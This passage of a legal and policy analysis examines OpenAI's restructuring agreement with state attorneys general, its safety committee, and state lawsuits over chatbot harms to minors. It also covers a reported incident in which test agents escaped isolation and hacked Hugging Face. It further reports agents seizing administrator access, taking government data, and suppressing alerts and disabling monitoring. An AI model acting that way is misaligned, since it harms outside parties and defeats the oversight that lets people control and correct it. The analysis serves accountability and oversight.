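Some breaches would have been obvious without internal documents, such as the nonprofit not having a second separate director by 28 October 2026, or OpenAI moving its headquarters to Texas without notice.

A breach of the mission-only rule would be much harder to prove. Clause 8, as written, requires the PBC's certificate to contain the rule, and the certificate does contain it. A director who let profit influence a safety decision would breach the certificate, but arguably not the MOU. Proof would probably require minutes or messages showing what the directors considered, and a director who thought about revenue but mentioned only the mission would leave very little evidence. For this reason, Not for Private Gain called on the attorneys general to require the SSC to record its reasons at the time of each important decision.

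The rule also applies only to directors. Employees make most of the decisions about how to test a model and when to stop, and many of those decisions may never reach a board. In such cases the attorneys general would have to show that the SSC or the nonprofit's directors had failed to supervise the business.

Bonta can sue over the MOU in San Francisco, and Jennings can enforce the duties of a Delaware nonprofit's directors. If the directors have neglected the mission, neither needs to prove a breach of a specific clause. The nonprofit could sue the PBC over the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, but most of the people who would have to authorise that lawsuit also sit on the PBC's board. Members of the public cannot enforce the MOU, which applies only to the two parties that signed it.

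Shareholders who meet the 2% minimum for lawsuits over balancing could also sue. Not for Private Gain put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that was still 26% of the company, a 2% holding was worth about $15 billion. After a stock-market listing, Delaware law would lower the minimum to $2 million of shares. A court might decide that no minimum applies to the mission-only rule, since the rule forbids balancing on safety. But few shareholders will pay for a lawsuit to make their company put profit second, unless an accident has already cost them money.

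The MOU sets no fine. A judge could order OpenAI to publish a report or supply the nonprofit with staff, but undoing the restructuring would be harder after investors had committed billions of dollars to it. Bonta could still try to reopen the original dispute if OpenAI had hidden an important fact during the review. His promise not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him (22), and he reserved all his other rights (28).

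### The second director and the first public report

OpenAI appointed its second separate director on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The new director, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training language models with human feedback. According to the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, he also joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

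California asks for "at least one current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it is slightly unclear whether Christiano counts. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Christiano clearly qualifies under Delaware's version, which asks only for two nonprofit directors who do not serve on the PBC's board. Advocates had also wanted a new director with relevant expertise.

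*OpenAI Report Card* called Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggested that it was a public-relations move. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors do still sit on both boards. But while the MOU required OpenAI to have a separate director by October, it did not require OpenAI to choose a critic. Christiano said on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Public alarm about OpenAI's security incidents is a more likely reason for choosing Christiano than the MOU.

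OpenAI had not published its first annual report when Not for Private Gain checked in early September. Clause 17 gives no date. The natural deadline was 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI could argue that it cannot report on a full year until the year has ended. The clause requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so a promotional account of medical grants might technically comply.

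Not for Private Gain therefore listed eight subjects for the report to cover. These included how OpenAI defines "safety and security", when the SSC had used its powers, and how the committee had learned of incidents. Another was how OpenAI would carry out its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it. The MOU requires the PBC to publish the charter (4), but the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

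### The safety committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

Delays cost OpenAI money, so they are better evidence of real authority than a written policy. Kolter was under oath, but he had an obvious interest in showing that his committee did its job. Not for Private Gain could not establish when or why the delays took place. The SSC had existed since 2024, so some delays may have come before the MOU, in which case they cannot be credited to it. The lack of resistance may mean managers accept the SSC's authority, or that the SSC had asked for delays they could easily tolerate.

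On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents' hacking skills but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about either decision at the time.

If the SSC knew about the security problem, it may have judged the risk badly. If it did not know, OpenAI's managers had failed to tell the committee about a problem it was supposed to oversee. Clause 9 covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so these decisions were within the SSC's remit. But clause 11 spells out in detail only the power to halt a release, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. The MOU is not explicit about whether the SSC can stop a test or a training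 run.

After the attack, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. The committee's part in other decisions that summer and autumn is unclear, because OpenAI has not said publicly whether the SSC ordered, approved or merely learned of its pauses in training and its September decision to shelve the release of its next model. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents as of early September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views.

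The same report said that the SSC has the final say on new models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release the week before. The SSC presumably approved Astra, or at least chose not to stop it. OpenAI had classed Astra as critical for cyberattacks, its highest risk level. In its safety framework, OpenAI had promised an update before any model reached that level, but Not for Private Gain found no such update when it checked just before the release. The SSC may have required good safeguards anyway, but outsiders cannot tell how carefully it made its decision without knowing its reasons.

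Staffing is an easier problem to fix. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the MOU when it claims that the foundation must staff the committee properly. Clause 13 obliges the PBC to supply whatever the nonprofit reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements. If the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors have either not asked for them or not insisted on getting them.

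Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some idea of why when he testified in Musk's case. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so he was not necessarily denying that the nonprofit supervises safety. But his description was strange, because the nonprofit has a committee that can halt the PBC's releases.

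### Five signs to watch

In November 2025, Not for Private Gain named five indicators that would show whether OpenAI took its new structure seriously. A year later, only one had clearly turned out well.

| Indicator | State by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards keep their two roles separate | Unknown; OpenAI had not described how they do so |
| A new, independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise | Met in September, when Christiano joined |
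| An independent and qualified chief executive for the nonprofit | Not met by early September |
| Staff and outside experts for the SSC | No public evidence of either |
| More public information | No annual report by early September, and the SSC's founding resolution was still unpublished |

The nonprofit has hired people mainly to give money away. In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year and appointed heads of programmes on disease and on AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It was also looking for an executive director to oversee those grants, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Hiring one would not fully meet the third indicator, because the advocates wanted a chief executive who could also challenge the PBC on safety.

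This spending is a large increase on the $7.6 million the nonprofit granted in 2024. It is also the part of the nonprofit's work that brings OpenAI good publicity. Nobody receives a grant when a model is delayed, and the PBC loses revenue, so the nonprofit has less incentive to hire people to oversee model releases.

### Why the attorneys general used other laws

In a 2025 statement from the California Department of Justice, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI's adherence to its mission. A year later he was investigating the company, but neither he nor Jennings had publicly accused it of breaching the agreement. The department's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) refers to California law and does not mention the MOU. When Bonta sued in November, the first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other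 Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes.

Those statutes probably suited him better. They allow civil penalties, which the MOU does not, and they let him challenge how OpenAI tested its models without proving what its directors were thinking. He lost nothing by choosing them, because the MOU leaves both sides' rights in other cases untouched (23). He also sued the OpenAI Foundation, which was supposed to provide the oversight, alongside the PBC.

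The complaint casts doubt on how much the regular meetings achieved. Clause 18 promises the attorney general "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, but Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither side has published what happened in the meetings or whether they took place on schedule.

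Advocates can ask Bonta to enforce the agreement but cannot enforce it themselves. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to look into the Cerebras contract after having urged him several times to investigate OpenAI. The coalition also tried to add pressure by warning that the unresolved dispute was a liability for anyone who invested in the company.

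That warning may matter more as OpenAI prepares to list its shares, possibly in 2027. If the listing changes the Class N rights, the nonprofit will have to notify the attorneys general, who will again be able to threaten a deal that has a deadline. If OpenAI leaves those rights alone, it may not have to notify them. The terms therefore give OpenAI a good reason to preserve the nonprofit's formal control, but do less to make the nonprofit use it.

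### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's founding promises. His *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025) described OpenAI as an independent charity, committed to safety and transparency, that he had co-founded and helped fund. He accused Altman and others of betraying it.

Standing was a problem for Musk from the start, because enforcing a charity's purpose is normally the attorney general's job. Musk's side asked the attorney general to join the case as a plaintiff. The attorney general had not agreed by November 2024, so the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) named him as a defendant, under a rule for people who are needed in a case but have not consented to join it. Since Musk had given OpenAI money, he could at least argue that it had broken its word to him personally. An ordinary ChatGPT user can't make that argument, even though the charity's mission is to benefit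 everyone.

The case went to trial in the spring of 2026, about six months after the restructuring closed. The new structure remained in place after the trial. In November, California sued both the foundation and the PBC, which were still separate organisations.

The lawsuit was more useful as a source of information. It put Kolter and Taylor under oath, and the public learned more about the SSC from this competitor's lawsuit than from the agreement that protects the committee's powers. The lawsuit also produced documents about the personal investments of OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that a US House committee has since opened an investigation, and that ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

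Musk is also a poor model for private enforcement. OpenAI could easily dismiss him as self-interested because he was a competitor. A donor with no commercial interest in the result would have won the attorney general's trust more easily, but would have had much more trouble paying for an expensive lawsuit that takes years.

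## Suing over safety claims and dangerous testing

State attorneys general can sue an AI company for deception under consumer-protection law or for creating a public nuisance. They don't need a donor's grievance like Musk's or a signed agreement like the MOU. Florida and California have brought both kinds of claim against OpenAI, but by mid-November 2026 no court had ruled on whether the claims were sound.

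### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well some experimental models could hack. The models powered AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI meant to confine the agents to an isolated environment, but they escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the breach from Hugging Face, and it announced the breach on 21 July.

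OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest much more in stopping agents that misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. It also said the attack had not affected customer data or how its products worked, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report. This could help OpenAI in court, because consumer-protection law mainly concerns harm to customers, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

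### How a safety claim becomes a legal claim

To sue for deception, a state has to find a statement and show that the company's conduct contradicted it. Rob Bonta in California and James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, both follow roughly these steps:

1. The company tells the public something about safety. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.
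2. The state finds evidence that the company did something else. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies.
3. The state argues that the difference would mislead customers. In Florida, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).
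4. The state asks for penalties and an injunction. To get penalties in Florida, it must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The state does not need to find a customer who relied on the false statement.

Both states also prohibit unfair practices. Florida counts a practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and no benefit outweighs it. California also prohibits unlawful practices, so the state can treat a breach of another law, such as a ban on unauthorised access to computers, as unfair competition.

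A public nuisance claim doesn't require the company to have made any statement about safety. In California, the state has to show that the conduct affects a community or a considerable number of people, and that the harm outweighs the conduct's social value. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. A nuisance claim fits the Hugging Face incident better than a deception claim does, because the people at risk may never have used an OpenAI product or read the company's safety claims.

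States have applied nuisance law to whole industries with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three paint companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of prescription opioids. Bonta's claim would stretch nuisance law less in one respect, because OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, whereas the opioid case concerned what happened after a company sold a lawful product.

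### From a letter to a lawsuit

Fifteen Republican attorneys general were the first to respond. Their letter to OpenAI became public on 3 August in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that the company keep all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe.

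A letter cannot compel a company to act, but the demand about records had some force because courts can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning. The other two demands had little publicly visible effect. OpenAI had already paused some training before the letter appeared. Two months later it fired three safety researchers, and they and the company disagree about why.

Alabama went further on 24 August, when the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. It called for records of OpenAI's safety procedures, its models' behaviour and the damage from the attack, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. The office addressed it to the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business. OpenAI said it was already reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would share a technical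 report with the authorities. It published its findings two days later, too soon for the subpoena to have prompted them. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to chatbot users, including five of the letter's other signatories but not Alabama.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It more often negotiates a settlement order and fines the company if it breaks the order. Such an order could make a voluntary safety statement binding for years.

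#### Florida

Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, weeks before the attack. Most of his complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT users, but he also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to test ChatGPT adequately while "actively undermining safety in the pursuit of profit". As evidence, he says that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review and that OpenAI dissolved safety research teams.

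The two sides spent much of the summer arguing over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because Uthmeier had cited a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The federal court had sent the case back to state court by 10 September, more than three months after Uthmeier sued, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claims.

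On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent guardrails and approval. He also sought several orders about children and marketing, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He based the request partly on Altman's calls for the industry to slow down, which had required almost nothing of Altman when he made them. Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

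OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most capable models three days earlier. The motion cannot have caused the pause, which came first. OpenAI also said it would work with Florida on rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". In mid-November the judge had still not ruled on the request, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

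#### California

Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, in September according to the Los Angeles Times or October according to IBTimes UK. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC for unfair competition and public nuisance.

Bonta presents the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice. An ninh Thủ đô reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's critical systems.

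Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". That figure comes from OpenAI's own count of losses of control, some of which may have harmed nobody. IBTimes UK noted that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions.

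### What the penalties could add up to

Bonta is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Suppose a judge counts every loss of control as one violation and holds both the foundation and the PBC responsible for all 80:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI was worth more than $850 billion. This penalty would be less than one two-millionth of that, too little to deter the company.

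The total could be far larger if the judge counts misled people instead, because one false statement can reach a million customers. California courts have some freedom in deciding what counts as a single violation. The figures for misled users below are invented.

| What the judge counts | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $135,000 |
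| Losses of control that OpenAI reported to Bonta | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Misled users in California | 100,000 | $500 million |
| Misled users in California | 1 million | $5 billion |

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each misleading communication, such as a brochure, so the upheld amount covered about 240,000 of them.

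Counting this way would be harder in OpenAI's case. OpenAI's specific statements about how it isolates and monitors its tests best support a deception claim, but few ChatGPT users are likely to have read them. Far more people will have seen its general assurances that ChatGPT is safe, but those are harder to prove false. Bonta would also have to tie the foundation to each violation, or the total would halve. A judge can also set the penalty below the $2,500 maximum after considering how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

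Florida's maximum penalty is higher, at $10,000 for each wilful violation, so a company that misled 100,000 Floridians could face a penalty of up to $1 billion if each person counted as a violation. If several states won similar cases, each could count violations against its own residents.

Even large penalties might not outweigh the commercial value of moving quickly. If two months of delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, California would need 200,000 violations by both defendants for the penalties to match that loss. The state would also have to win, probably years after the sales.

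### Why the injunction matters more

An injunction applies to what a company does next, and breaking one is contempt of court. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the state could show that and ask the judge for further penalties, without having to prove deception or nuisance again.

The plaintiffs want different court orders. Bonta's lawsuit would force OpenAI to use secure testing environments and monitoring systems (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The eight states that sued in October want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026). Four nonprofits went further on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business and asked a San Francisco court to freeze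 the companies' models at their current level of ability (Athrappully, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, 2026).

| Plaintiff | Order requested | What a judge would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| California | Secure testing environments and monitoring | Whether agents can escape, and whether staff would find out in time |
| Florida | No new models without independent guardrails and approval | Who is independent, and what counts as a new model |
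| Eight other states | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Which values count, and how anyone could prove a model follows them |
| Nonprofits | Nothing more capable than each company's best current model | How to compare models that are better at different things |

California's order would be the easiest to enforce because outside security experts could attack the test environment, check the monitoring records and report to the judge. No accepted test can establish that a model shares human values, so the eight states' order might work as a ban even though they wrote it as a condition.

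Bonta may also have asked for less because a halt to model development would cost California far more than it would cost Florida, though he has not given this as a reason. AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

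The order Florida is requesting could take effect soonest, because Uthmeier wants it before trial. Judges usually grant such an order only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. Uthmeier can cite the attack and OpenAI's own warnings as evidence of urgency. OpenAI can reply that it has already paused its riskiest training, though it decides when to resume.

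A judge may also hesitate to grant Uthmeier more before the trial than the state originally asked for at the end of it. The final orders he requested in June do not mention new models, though he did ask the court to stop OpenAI's unfair practices, including offering a product without adequate safety testing.

### Would the claims hold up in court?

#### Vague promises and public warnings

Courts generally treat vague praise of one's own product as opinion, which customers should not take literally. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core" to its mission, which Uthmeier quotes, is probably this kind of praise. His claim about "adequate" testing is a little stronger, but experts can disagree about what is adequate. A claim of constant oversight is much easier to test, because whether staff watched the agents is a question of fact. Bonta's case may therefore depend on OpenAI's exact words, including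 whether it described what it was already doing or only what it hoped to do.

Bonta points out that OpenAI has also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he uses the warnings to show that the company could have foreseen the attack. But the warnings also help OpenAI, because it can argue that it did not hide the danger. A possible reply is that OpenAI warned people about the technology in general while reassuring them about its own tests.

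The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 reported privately supports a different argument, that OpenAI misled people by omission. This argument would be persuasive if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but much weaker if it had described them as examples.

Another difficulty is that consumer-protection laws apply to business dealings. Florida's covers advertising, offering and supplying goods and services, but OpenAI was not selling the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. Pennsylvania blurs this distinction in its announcement by saying OpenAI "released" the model. The states can reply that OpenAI used its reputation for careful testing to sell its other products, and that a business choosing an AI supplier would want to know whether the supplier's security claims were true.

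#### Who caused the harm

In private lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that a chatbot is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The same defence could be used against parts of Uthmeier's case, but it doesn't work well against Bonta's, because no outside criminal took part in the Hugging Face attack. California law also bars developers from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofits cited this law in their own lawsuit.

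For a nuisance claim, whether the harm is widespread enough is a harder question. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at one company is a wrong against that company, which can sue for itself, and that the risk of future attacks is too speculative to count as harm to a community. Bonta's best reply would be to cite the other incidents, particularly those involving government databases. How much they help him depends on what happened in each one, and OpenAI has given his office few details.

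He also has to show that the danger continues. OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests more securely and restricted their access to the internet. But in October it disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If that happened under the improved safeguards, it would badly weaken OpenAI's claim to have fixed the problem.

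#### Whether judges should supervise AI research

In another case, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for. He wrote in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay republished by Today Headline, that OpenAI responded by calling AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president rather than the courts.

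This objection is strongest against Florida and the nonprofits. A county judge in Florida, with little expertise and no power over foreign competitors, would be deciding whether a California company could develop models for the whole world. A legislature could hear from many more experts and apply the same rule to everyone.

It is weaker against California's request. Judges often order companies to contain a hazard and appoint experts to check the work, and they can do so without deciding how quickly AI should advance. OpenAI says it is already improving its isolation and monitoring. An injunction or a settlement on the same terms would mostly keep the company from dropping those measures when they became inconvenient.

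### Whether companies would promise less

If detailed safety promises can lead to lawsuits, cautious lawyers may tell companies to stop making them. A company could replace "we monitor every test" with "we take monitoring seriously", which would be hard for a court to find false and impossible for a watchdog group to check. Other companies might make the same change after seeing what happened to OpenAI.

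The nuisance claim reduces this incentive, because a company that says nothing about its tests can still be liable if they endanger the public. Laws that require companies to publish safety policies reduce it further. Business customers will also keep asking suppliers specific questions about security, and a company that refuses to answer may lose the sale. Some promises would become narrower, but this would make them more useful if companies then kept promises they would otherwise have ignored.

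Lawsuits may do more damage to honest reporting. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, and he also relies on the company's public disclosures and its research on how hard it is to supervise capable models. A company that looked less carefully for losses of control would have given him less evidence. States could reduce this problem by seeking lower penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and higher ones for those it conceals. Bonta partly makes this distinction in his complaint, since he accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation as well as losing control of its agents.

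### OpenAI's objection that the problem is industry-wide

OpenAI is right that other companies have had this problem too. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, according to Scripps News. But this is rarely a legal defence, since a state can sue one company without suing every other company that broke the same law. Bonta could also point to the size of the July attack and OpenAI's failure to notice it.

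The objection is stronger on policy grounds. An injunction against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, and if it stopped OpenAI from training new models, customers and researchers could move to competitors whose tests were no safer. An order to contain dangerous tests is less likely to have this effect, because it would burden OpenAI less and competitors could adopt the same precautions before a state sued them too.

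The nonprofits avoided the problem by suing five companies at once, but unlike an attorney general, they must first establish standing. California requires private plaintiffs in unfair-competition cases to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the state's medical association, provided the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

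## Pressure after harm to identifiable people

Parents whose child has died can get a court to hear their case far more easily than the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November. Every US state lets close relatives sue over a wrongful death, even if the company never made a promise about safety. The relatives' lawyers can demand internal documents, a jury may decide the case, and journalists can report a story that readers understand without technical knowledge.

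A named victim makes the inequality *p* × *L* > *C* more likely to hold by changing all three terms. A lawsuit becomes more likely, and losing it would do more damage to the company's reputation. Conceding also usually requires less of the company, because families and officials tend to ask for a change to the product rather than a delay to the next model. Companies can therefore give way quickly. *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps* (Duffy, 2025) describes how Meta called a newspaper's findings about its chatbots' sexual role-play with minors "manufactured", yet restricted such conversations within days.

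### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, many of them based on celebrities or fictional figures. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. Two more families also sued, and in April 2025 two US senators demanded information about how the company protected young users. Character.AI had added safety measures by then, but when Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for parents, tested the service with Stanford researchers that month, it still got sexual content and dangerous advice, Duffy reported.

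On 29 October 2025, about a year after the first lawsuit, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a large concession for a company whose active users spend an average of two hours a day on the service. By then it also faced state investigations and a new California law on companion chatbots, so the decision cannot be credited to the families' lawsuits alone.

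OpenAI moved faster. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as 13-year-olds and got harmful advice in reply to more than half of 1,200 prompts, according to MyNorthwest's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to simulated teens in minutes*. OpenAI responded with a statement on how ChatGPT was supposed to behave. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI said the same day that parental controls were coming and launched them 34 days later. It had probably begun work on the controls before the lawsuit, so the suit may have affected their timing more than the decision to introduce them.

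Forty-two attorneys general wrote to 13 companies in December 2025 about deaths linked to chatbots. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings (Connecticut Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). Later in December, OpenAI published new rules for how its models should treat teenagers, including bans on romantic role-play and on advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from their parents (Fox News, *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*). The rules cover what the chatbot should say but don't address how OpenAI tests it or when it would withdraw it.

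#### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate mode for under-18s, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media tried about 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and called the new mode an "unacceptable risk". Some protections worked. In KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the lead tester told NPR that the chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance.

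The alerts to parents did much worse. Testers linked a dozen teen accounts to parent accounts and used each one for up to an hour to write about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent got an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and told Marketplace that most of the tests may have ended too soon (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026).

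Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that alerts did go out on much older accounts. But those accounts also held weeks of troubling conversations, so either the age of the accounts or the accumulated warning signs could have triggered the alerts. Testers could separate these two explanations by repeating the experiment on accounts linked a week earlier and left unused.

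The objection does not explain the crisis-hotline results, which do not depend on a parent's account. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of the group's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases before the launch and 23% afterwards, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. References to a specific medical or mental-health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%.

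Age detection may be a bigger problem than either, because a teenager who never enters teen mode gets none of its protections. When testers on adult accounts said they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged their age but did not switch modes. OpenAI's foundation partly funds the testers' institute, so the company cannot easily dismiss them as hostile.

#### Eight states and a bankruptcy

On 14 October 2026, a week after Common Sense Media published its results, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. They want changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, along with penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

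Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* noted that some of those allegations may concern events before the August launch. A new safety feature can prevent future injuries and the lawsuits they would cause, but it does not cancel liability for past injuries. OpenAI therefore got less legal protection from its concession than it might have hoped.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses as well as computing and staff costs, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Early in the year, Character.AI and its licensing partner Google had agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. Kentucky and Pennsylvania then sued Character.AI too, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported.

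A large fine is a weak threat against a company that cannot pay its existing bills, and the states turned instead to the sale of Character.AI's assets. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any buyer should have to verify users' ages, limit minors' conversations, provide safeguards for people in crisis and let users delete their data, according to UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections*. They also reserved the right to challenge a sale without adequate protections.

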